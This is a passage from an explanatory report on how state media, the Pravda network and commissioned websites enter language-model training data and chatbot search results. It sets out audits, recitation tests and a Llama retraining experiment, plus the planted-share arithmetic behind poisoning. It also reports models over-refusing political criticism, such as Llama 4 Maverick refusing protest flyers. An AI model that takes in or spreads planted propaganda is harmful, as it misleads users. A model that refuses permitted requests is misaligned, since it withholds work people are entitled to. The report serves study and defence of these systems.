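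Graf and colleagues also edited only stored pages and tested posting only on private copies of blogging software, because posting comments on real websites might have harmed the sites or their users. Their figures therefore don't account for moderators, spam filters or the chance that a crawler doesn't return after the comment appears.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides some evidence from the live web, although the text it tracked was meant to waste crawlers' time or damage models, not to promote anyone. The researchers checked eight sites that Reddit users had identified as serving such text. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents containing it from three of the sites in the first half of 2026. It stored none from the other five, partly because some blocked AI crawlers or limited the rate of requests.

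Researchers searched FineWeb, a published training dataset built from Common Crawl, for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in the two crawls they searched, and one was in FineWeb. That page contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. In the researchers' reconstruction of the pipeline, 3.0 per cent of archived Nepenthes pages survived, so about one of the 36 would be expected to reach the dataset.

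That match is a good sign for estimates based on simulated filtering. But the people who ran the three captured sites planted the text on their own pages, where no moderator could remove it. The estimate for comments has not been checked in a comparable way.

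## Chinese state media in training corpora and in chatbots' answers

A government that controls its press can get text into a training corpus without posting comments on other people's websites. Its newspapers publish every day, usually without a paywall, and other sites copy their articles. In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced such text from Chinese state media towards the answers of commercial chatbots. They published the results in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They concede in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their Good Authority article for general readers, that no single study could prove the link, because the companies keep their training data secret.

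### State-written text in an open corpus

In the first study, researchers searched CulturaX, an open dataset built from web crawls, whose Chinese part contains 189.5 million documents. They compared it with two collections described in Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*. One held 530,694 newspaper articles based on government-written scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. The researchers call both kinds of text state-coordinated media.

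The project's website explains the matching in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*. Software broke every document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the results using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b list how often each sequence occurs in the two texts. The score is 0 if the texts share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. A document counted as a match if it scored 0.2 or above. Two short texts with 100 different sequences each would need to share 20, which a single copied passage of 24 words could contain. A match is therefore good evidence of copying but not of approval, since a critical article that quotes an official statement at length could also match.

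About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part. Among documents containing political keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. It was highest for terms about plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee.

Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. A developer who dropped every official site from the corpus would therefore still keep most copies of the state media text.

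The researchers note that 1.64 per cent is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first figure includes state text found on any site, including copies, while the second includes only text on Wikipedia's own domain. Matches on government and news domains make up roughly 0.2 per cent of the documents, about five times Wikipedia's share.

### What commercial models can recite

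Outsiders can search CulturaX but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's training corpora, so the second study tested whether those companies' models could reproduce memorized text from state media. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases distinctive of state-coordinated text and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, gave a model the first half of each phrase and had it continue the text.

*Memorization Evidence* scores a model's ending by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn it into the real one, then dividing by the length. A score below 0.4 counted as memorised, so a ten-character ending could contain three mistakes. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, completed 3 to 10 per cent of the state phrases, at least as often as they completed the general ones.

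This suggests that such text appeared in the models' training data, probably many times. It doesn't show how much there was or which sites it came from. Official Chinese prose is also formulaic, so a model might sometimes correctly predict an ending that wasn't in its training data, and the general phrases only partly control for this.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed a model's training data themselves. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the researchers chose it because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media.

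The researchers continued the model's pretraining on three kinds of Chinese text in separate runs: scripted news, other state-controlled news, and general web text from CulturaX. They compared each retrained model's answers with those of a baseline with instruction tuning but no extra pretraining. If the new text had no effect, a retrained model would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

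After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the baseline model to Chinese-language questions about China's leaders, institutions and politics almost 80 per cent of the time. A slight softening counts as much towards this figure as a complete reversal. In one reversal, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered that it is. After retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy and cited the official concept of "people's democracy".

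*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web text, the control, had the smallest. Training on more Chinese text therefore accounts for some of the shift, but not for the differences between the three. State media may also have caused some of the shift in the control, because at the rate found in CulturaX, 6,400 random documents would include about 105 that match state media.

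The slant also spread to other languages. It was weaker in English than in Chinese, and it spread most to languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, which share some tokens with Chinese.

The researchers urge caution about the Llama experiment because a model is more easily influenced by documents it was trained on recently. In a commercial corpus, 6,400 articles would be scattered among billions of others, and later training might remove much of the slant, as it did in Graf and colleagues' test on brands. The experiment is therefore better evidence that state media can slant a model than of how much it has slanted the models people use.

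### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, they should also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth and fifth studies tested this by comparing each model's answers in the two languages, which requires no access to its training data.

Waight and colleagues report a test in which nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had been prompted in. For questions about China, the participants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. For questions about other subjects, their choices were no different from chance.

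The researchers also used language models as judges. Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so any bias in a judge towards its own family's style wouldn't obviously favour the Chinese answer.

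The pattern also appeared with real users' questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The result therefore doesn't depend on the researchers having chosen unusually loaded questions. But answering a question about Xi Jinping gives a model more freedom than summarising an article about him, so the size of the gap could be quite different in summaries.

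### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each country is home to at least 70 per cent of its main language's speakers, so most text in that language comes from one media environment. The researchers used a total of 6,051 prompts to ask four models, in English and in the local language, about each country's leaders and institutions. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking of how freely journalists can work.

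Answers in the local language favoured the people in power more in countries where the press was less free. In countries with a free press, they differed little from the English answers, and in a few cases they were slightly less favourable.

The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from Norway in other ways. Some of their languages have little text online, so a model's training data may contain fewer damaging facts in those languages, which could lead it to give vague, polite answers. The Chinese studies make state media a more plausible explanation, but they can't establish it for Turkmenistan or Vietnam.

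### The tests repeated on newer models

The *Nature* paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The team therefore repeated its tests on newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Model Audit*, nine models answered 828 questions about six countries in both languages, and a panel of six models judged the pairs of answers. Every model described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese.

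The new audit drops any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original sent refusals to the judge, where they usually lost to real answers. This makes the comparison cleaner but excludes many questions for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 22.5 per cent. In the new *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek refused 33.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 per cent. The link between press freedom and favourable answers was still clear with GPT-5.5.

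DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows a weakness in comparing languages. Its Chinese answers about China won only 59 per cent of the time, which looks fairly balanced. The real reason is that its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* corrects for this by also comparing different models in the same language. It gives each model and language a strength s, estimated so that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

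where "beats" means that a judge finds answer i more favourable than answer j. DeepSeek had about 40 times the odds of the average model, which means that it would win about 98 per cent of comparisons with an average opponent. A small gap between languages can thus mean that a model is balanced in both or slanted in both.

The ten newer models in the recitation test completed state phrases more often than the older ones. Changes to the test may explain some of the increase. The new scoring uses the best match anywhere in the completion, and the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which gave them more chances to match. They were also instructed to continue the text without commentary.

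### Other explanations for the language gap

Two findings count against the explanation that chatbots are simply more polite in Chinese. In the human ratings, the Chinese answers were no more favourable when the question wasn't about China, and in the Llama experiment, scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese text. However, the language gap extends to Russia and North Korea. State media could explain this as well if Chinese outlets cover friendly governments favourably, but so could a general shortage of criticism of those governments in Chinese.

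The later stages of training are a more serious rival. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training, a term for the fine-tuning and other steps that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. They wrote 79 scenarios in which two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's aircraft, and made the models choose which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' names and roles to cancel out other habits. Their score is

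log P(China) − log P(other country)

so 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China.

In English, six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral, with scores between −0.73 and −0.15. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training, even though its pretraining data was mostly Chinese, and +2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1. If state media in the corpus were enough to make a model favour China, Qwen should have done so before post-training. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a pretrained model might have a bias their test didn't detect.

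The comparison of languages is more relevant to the chatbot audits. The table gives the change in score from English prompts to Chinese ones, and a positive number means a move towards China.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 (US) | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 (US) | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | +0.13 | −0.99 |
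| Baichuan 2 (China) | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (China) | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 (China) | +0.81 | +0.25 |

Before any post-training, all seven models leaned more towards China in Chinese, which fits the explanation that the lean comes from training data, though most of the shifts were small. In the three Western models, the gap was larger after post-training. The gap may have grown in a similar way in GPT and Claude. If Western developers do most of their post-training in English, a critical attitude towards Beijing might not carry over fully into Chinese answers.

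This is only a possibility, because Bladon and Bent found no reliable difference across all seven models between the language gaps before and after post-training. Mistral's numbers are particularly uncertain because it almost never gave one of the permitted answers before post-training. All the models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A model that learned caution in post-training could also appear to favour the Chinese government. Osmonbekov describes tests of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta. The models refused an average of 34 per cent of requests for political criticism in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 per cent in five freer ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, and one response included a note that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal"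 in China. This looks more like a safety rule applied too widely than the influence of state newspapers in the training data. But it would explain the language gap only if models were more cautious in Chinese.

There is strong evidence that training corpora contain Chinese state media text and that this text can slant a model. Models also answer differently in Chinese than in English. Nobody has measured how much of that difference in commercial models comes from state media and how much from post-training. To measure it, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without the documents that match state media text.

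### Whether to call it poisoning

The Chinese case doesn't meet Hershkovitz's definition of poisoning on present evidence, because that definition requires intent. The researchers believe that the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional", as quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech. Margaret Roberts, one of them, told UC San Diego that the results are not evidence that governments "control media systems with chatbots in mind". China's Publicity Department was scripting newspaper articles for human readers.

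The ferry company can increase the planted share, p / (p + h), only by raising p, the number of its own documents. A government can also lower h, the number written by everyone else, by stopping journalists from publishing criticism. The effect is similar to deleting unflattering examples from the training data.

A ministry could start trying to influence language models without visibly changing the text it publishes. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the researchers' warning that being able to affect models may encourage political actors to do more to shape what is freely available online. A ministry that began to write for crawlers might publish the same articles on more sites. Outsiders would then need evidence from inside the ministry to tell poisoning from ordinary propaganda.

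### When independent publishers block crawlers

State media can also gain a larger share of a corpus because other publishers leave it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and the multilingual FineWeb-2. They used a broad definition of state media that includes the BBC, and divided the outlets into editorially independent and state-controlled ones.

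Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages in the English crawls rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The share jumped twice. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled ones changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers blocking crawlers.

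The figure of 93 per cent is easy to misread, because state media as a whole is a small and shrinking part of English data. Multiplying the published shares gives a rough idea of what happened:

| Share of English pages, per cent | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Independent outlets | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Controlled outlets' share of all English pages barely grew. What nearly vanished was the independent public broadcasting that used to appear beside it.

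Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classifications to every year, so the label "controlled" includes the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America. With the 2022 classifications, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent, so the trend doesn't depend on using the 2025 ones.

Commercial and local newspapers have been blocking crawlers too. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit a website and which pages they may collect. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI crawlers generally respect it. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, up from 23 per cent in September 2023. Only 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites do. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the reputable sites now block Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5 per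 cent of the misinformation sites.

These blocks help anyone who wants to slant a model, because they lower h. If newspapers block the crawler and Tarrow's 5,000 honest pages fall by half, the 250 planted pages rise from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent of the total.

Developers can make up some of the loss by licensing news archives, as several do, and by using older crawls, which still hold articles from before the blocks. The gap is therefore likely to be widest for recent events and for developers who rely on free web data.

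### Languages with little text online

In some languages, state media makes up a large share of the text available for training models. It supplies 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian pages. Controlled outlets account for about three-fifths of the state-media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian. In Khmer, state media supplies 6.8 per cent of pages, and 85 per cent of those come from controlled outlets. Norwegian Nynorsk also has a high share, at 7.7 per cent, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters.

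Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster with a Uyghur service, also counts as controlled because it belongs to the US Agency for Global Media. The Uyghur figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the text comes from Beijing. Competing governments may have written much of the Uyghur text in a model's training data.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues put the share of state media at only 0.2 per cent, far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The studies used different datasets and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own domains, whereas Waight and colleagues searched for copied phrases on any site. The 12 per cent of those matches that came from government and news domains also make up about 0.2 per cent of the Chinese documents. If reposting is as common in other languages, state media's real share of the Uyghur or Belarusian web is higher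 than a count of domains suggests.

These shares show that a few outlets might be enough to dominate the online text of a language that has little of it. If a bank trained a sentiment classifier on Belarusian web text, some of the training data would be the government's descriptions of itself.

Li and colleagues tested how such an imbalance affects retrieval, though not training. They gave four older models 720 questions about disputed territories and let them search state-media articles. In one setting, the models could search only Russian outlets for a question in Russian, and only Ukrainian outlets for one in Ukrainian. In another, they could search the outlets of every country that claimed the territory. Pooling the sources made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but these answers also agreed least with Wikipedia about which country the territory belonged to.

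## The Pravda network and whether it changes chatbots' answers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. It has few human readers, and several researchers think its operators publish mainly for machines. China's Publicity Department, by contrast, scripted its articles for human readers, though language models learned from them too.

In *Portal Kombat* (2024), VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering foreign influence online, counted 193 sites in three groups. The oldest 147 date from 2013 onwards and target readers in Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 appeared between April and December 2022 and mostly target Russian speakers in Ukraine. The five "pravda" sites, which gave the network its usual name, began publishing in June 2023 for readers in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking countries.

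The network does no reporting of its own. Its software copies text from Russian news agencies, pro-Russian Telegram channels and official websites, and translates it where necessary. One French article mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months but averaged only about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

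The usual figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024. It appears in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. But nobody counted that year's articles. The figure comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), whose researchers counted the articles on 10 of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours in early 2025. They found an average of 213.4 per site and scaled it up:

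213.4 articles × 97 sites × 182.5 two-day periods ≈ 3.8 million a year

The researchers rounded down to "more than 3.6 million". One Serbian-language site supplied over half of the articles in the sample, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The network probably publishes millions of articles a year, but many are copies of the same text on different sites.

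### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that language models will absorb and repeat it. Its researchers think the Pravda network may be doing this, because the network's sites are so unpleasant for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. They also note that the first "pravda" site dates from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They consider two other motives, which could apply at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and Wikipedia editors come across their material, or to make claims more believable through repetition.

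The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sites created in 2022 already copied text in bulk and used nearly the same template, and most of them were online before ChatGPT. One would also expect bad design and small audiences from a cheap automated operation that failed to attract readers. VIGINUM found that the French site ranked at the top of Google for some rare, specific searches about current events. Good search rankings help a site reach both people and chatbots that search the web.

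Sadeghi and Blachez report a more direct statement of intent from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that he promoted the idea to officials, but it isn't a statement by the people who run the Pravda network. Their intent remains a reasonable inference from how the sites behave.

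### What has reached the crawlers

The network's articles are now entering the archives that developers use for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, but ordinary publishers do the same.

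DFRLab compares the Pravda network with the finding that 250 documents can poison a model. But that attack used a made-up trigger, whereas Pravda's articles about Ukraine compete with a huge amount of other text on the war.

The researchers tested whether a model had learned from propaganda by running a recitation test, like the one for Chinese state media, on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no chat training. When given the opening of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages. Either Meta's filters removed those pages or the model was trained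 on them without memorising them.

The researchers couldn't run the same test on Pravda articles, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its material after that. DFRLab still concludes that "LLM training data has already been compromised". The evidence supports that claim for RT, but for Pravda it shows only that the text is available to developers.

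The Pravda network's claims can also enter training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, nearly four-fifths of them in Russian or Ukrainian. A Wikipedia sentence that relies on a linked article can end up in a training corpus, even though the link doesn't bring in the article's own text.

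### Six audits with different results

Most of the public argument about the network concerns audits, in which researchers ask chatbots questions and check the answers. Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in the rest. One question, quoted by Daily Declaration (2025), was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did. In an audit of other Russian claims the year before, NewsGuard used neutral questions, leading questions and open requests for disinformation.

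For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues entered 13 prompts into four chatbots. They ran each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

Three audits from 2026 looked at wider sets of propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The British think tank Demos tested 50 claims in English, French and German, all from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots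 citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover.

The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Greene and Shapiro used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models, or about three per question from each model.

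| Audit | Questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (NewsGuard) | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 10 chatbots | 33.5 per cent of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, 10 of them very specific | 4 chatbots | 5 per cent supported a false claim |
| NPR | 30 questions on 15 recent false stories | 6 chatbots | About 75 per cent debunked the story |
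| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | 5 models | 16.6 per cent served propaganda, 52 per cent rejected the claim |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 2 models | 70 and 71 per cent repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | 5 models | Under 10 per cent matched a Kremlin narrative |

The rates differ partly because the teams counted answers differently. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it added a warning. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, for example, Anthropic's Claude passed on the Russian Defence Ministry's announcement but added that it had found no independent confirmation. If we count only the answers that presented a claim as true, the rates fall to about 20 per cent for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral. NPR was stricter and counted any partly wrong answer as a failure.

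A chatbot's answers to the same question can also vary by chance. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from stating flatly that Russia had taken the village to denying that there was any evidence for it. A single answer to each question is therefore a poor measure of how a model treats a claim.

### How the questions change the result

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample makes a result less precise but doesn't push it upwards, and Alyukov and colleagues got one of the lowest rates in the table with only 13 prompts. The choice of questions probably matters more. The abstract of the preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, also criticises earlier audits for building their questions in an opaque way.

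Suppose a share q of an audit's questions concern topics with almost no reliable coverage, often called data voids. If a chatbot repeats false claims at rate r₁ on those questions and r₂ on all others, the audit will report

R = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂

If a chatbot had a hypothetical rate of 30 per cent on data-void questions and 2 per cent on all others, its overall rate would be 30 per cent in an audit made up entirely of data-void questions. The same chatbot's overall rate would be 4.8 per cent if they were a tenth of the questions.

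The Harvard study offers some direct evidence for this. Five of its prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned famous claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14 links to Pravda sites, the obscure ones produced 20, and the ones about famous claims produced none. Greene and Shapiro likewise found that models matched Kremlin narratives less often on ordinary questions about Ukraine than on questions built from propaganda.

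Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to what someone following the war is likely to read. GDI's result is more informative for someone deciding whether to plant a story about a village few journalists have heard of, because a propagandist can choose the topic and an invented event starts out with no reliable coverage. It is unclear how often real users ask about such stories. Google told NPR that its questions were "rare" and unrepresentative, but companies publish little data that would let anyone check.

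Alyukov and colleagues argue that their results count against LLM grooming. If grooming had worked, they would expect chatbots to link to Pravda for all kinds of prompts, but they found such links only where better sources were scarce. However, a link mainly shows what a search found, so it is weak evidence about training. Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, as noted in an article in Riddle, because a network that republishes everything will fill many data voids whether or not anyone targeted them.

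Unlike the other audits, NPR's also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore reduce how much propaganda someone sees, but a search user who reads only the AI summary may see more.

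These audits all check for false claims or suspect links, so they would miss slanted wording. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined how models frame the war, including their emotional language and choice of place names. Models had stable leanings that standard factual tests didn't detect. A chatbot could correctly deny that Ukraine bombed its own monastery, one of the stories in NPR's test, and still summarise the war in language that favours Russia.

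### Telling training from retrieval

A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have learned it in training or found it through a web search while answering. A tester can distinguish the two by turning search off and asking again, or by asking about something that happened after the model's training data ends, which the model can't have learned about in training.

| | Story from before the training cutoff | Story from after the cutoff |
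|---|---|---|
| Search off | Training, or a guess | A guess |
| Search on | Training, retrieval or a guess | Retrieval, or a guess |

A leading question supplies the false claim, so guesses appear in every cell. A model asked why Zelensky banned Truth Social may invent a reason without having encountered the story. A careful audit would therefore include leading questions about events that the researchers made up and never published. If the model accepts these invented claims as often as it accepts Pravda's, the network has had no measurable effect.

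DFRLab came closest to testing training alone, because a model that only continues a text has no search results to draw on. But its model was too old to have been trained on Pravda's articles. NPR used the second method, perhaps unintentionally. The stories it asked about first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and it collected the answers in mid-July, so the models must have got at least the newest stories from search or from the questions. The same applies to GDI's question about Volnoye, because Russian state media reported the village's capture on 19 July 2026 and the models' answers included news from that summer.

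The other audits don't cleanly separate the effects of training from those of search. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites, where search was available, and the Demos audit counted answers that cited the outlet's articles. Greene and Shapiro's account of the study gives only an overall rate of agreement with Kremlin narratives.

Four months before NewsGuard's audit of March 2025, Common Crawl had stored only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site, so that archive can't have contributed much Pravda text to the chatbots tested. The training data could still have included the same stories, because developers also run their own crawlers and the stories appear in the Russian outlets that the network copies. Even so, retrieval is the more likely explanation for most of the 33.5 per cent. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of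 chatbots, although readers have often taken their report as evidence of poisoned training.

A third method is to block particular sites, which can help show which publisher was responsible. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Among 34 matched answers, the number with those sites in the search results fell from 30 to 1, but the number that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but this may be because other sites carried the same claims. That is a particular problem with Pravda, because almost everything it publishes first appeared elsewhere.

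Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and his colleagues found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, according to NPR. Fact checks add honest documents about a false story, so planted articles make up a smaller share of the training data on that story.

### False claims that search picked up quickly

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, a video appeared online falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people saw it in a day. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the research company Graphika and others traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for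 fake whistleblower videos.

By the next morning, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the false claim, according to NewsGuard. The claim almost certainly reached them through search, since no developer trains and releases a new model overnight, although Brandt writes that the models "absorbed" the material. The speed helped the group because fact-checkers had published little by then. Brandt says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. Its video may have been the only material available on the question.

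The sources that AI Overview cited didn't mention the accusation. GDI had a similar difficulty with Claude, which sometimes searched the web without citing sources. Audits that only count links to propaganda sites will therefore miss some of those sites' influence.

A group of Reddit users planted a false claim more openly, posting that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice president bit him. For a time, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo gave that cause and date of death when people asked whether Trump was dead. This account is less well supported than the Talarico case because it comes from an Australian advertising trade magazine, AdNews (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026). Reddit told the magazine that it had taken no action because the group was clearly satire. DuckDuckGo appears to have since corrected the summary.

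### Articles commissioned for chatbots

The clearest evidence that governments pay for text aimed at chatbots concerns Israel, not Russia. Anika Collier Navaroli, in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?*, describes a website that presented itself as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days. She writes that an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government. Her sources are *The Guardian* and a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank.

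*Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian cybersecurity news site, identifies it as the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Almost every headline was a question someone might type into a chatbot. The firm, Piro, sells a service that structures and sources articles according to how language models judge a page's credibility. The institute now discloses the funding but says the sponsor doesn't choose its topics or approve its conclusions. When ChatGPT searched the web, it found several of the institute's reports but also warned about the dispute over who was behind them.

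This is a form of generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing and arranging web pages so that chatbots will use them. Companies mostly do it to promote brands. The Demos researchers told Nilsson-Julien that hostile states could easily adopt the industry's methods, though they weren't accusing the industry of working for those states. They think the Foundation to Battle Injustice already uses such methods, surrounding its articles with technical details that make them more visible to AI systems.

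Antipov also describes Clock Tower X, a company run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. It built ten websites with material about Israel under a contract that explicitly includes content meant to influence how GPT models frame their answers. The contract is much stronger evidence of intent than anything known about Pravda. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited the sites in some tests, which shows that the sites had an effect through search. Common Crawl also captured their pages 912 times between January and June 2026, so the articles could end up in training data, but no one has shown that they have changed a trained model.

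## Which applications are most exposed

Companies build language models into products that rate headlines, track reputations and rank goods, as well as into chatbots. A slant of the same size would do more harm in some of these products than in others. Six questions help to tell which:

- Are many different outputs acceptable? If so, a model can favour a company without making a mistake that anyone could point to.
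- Does the output depend on a name? The name can then serve as the trigger.
- Does the product add up results over many texts? Random errors tend to cancel out in a total, but a slant doesn't.
- Does an action follow before anyone reads the text? An editor may get suspicious of a cheerful summary of a ferry fire, but a trading program won't.
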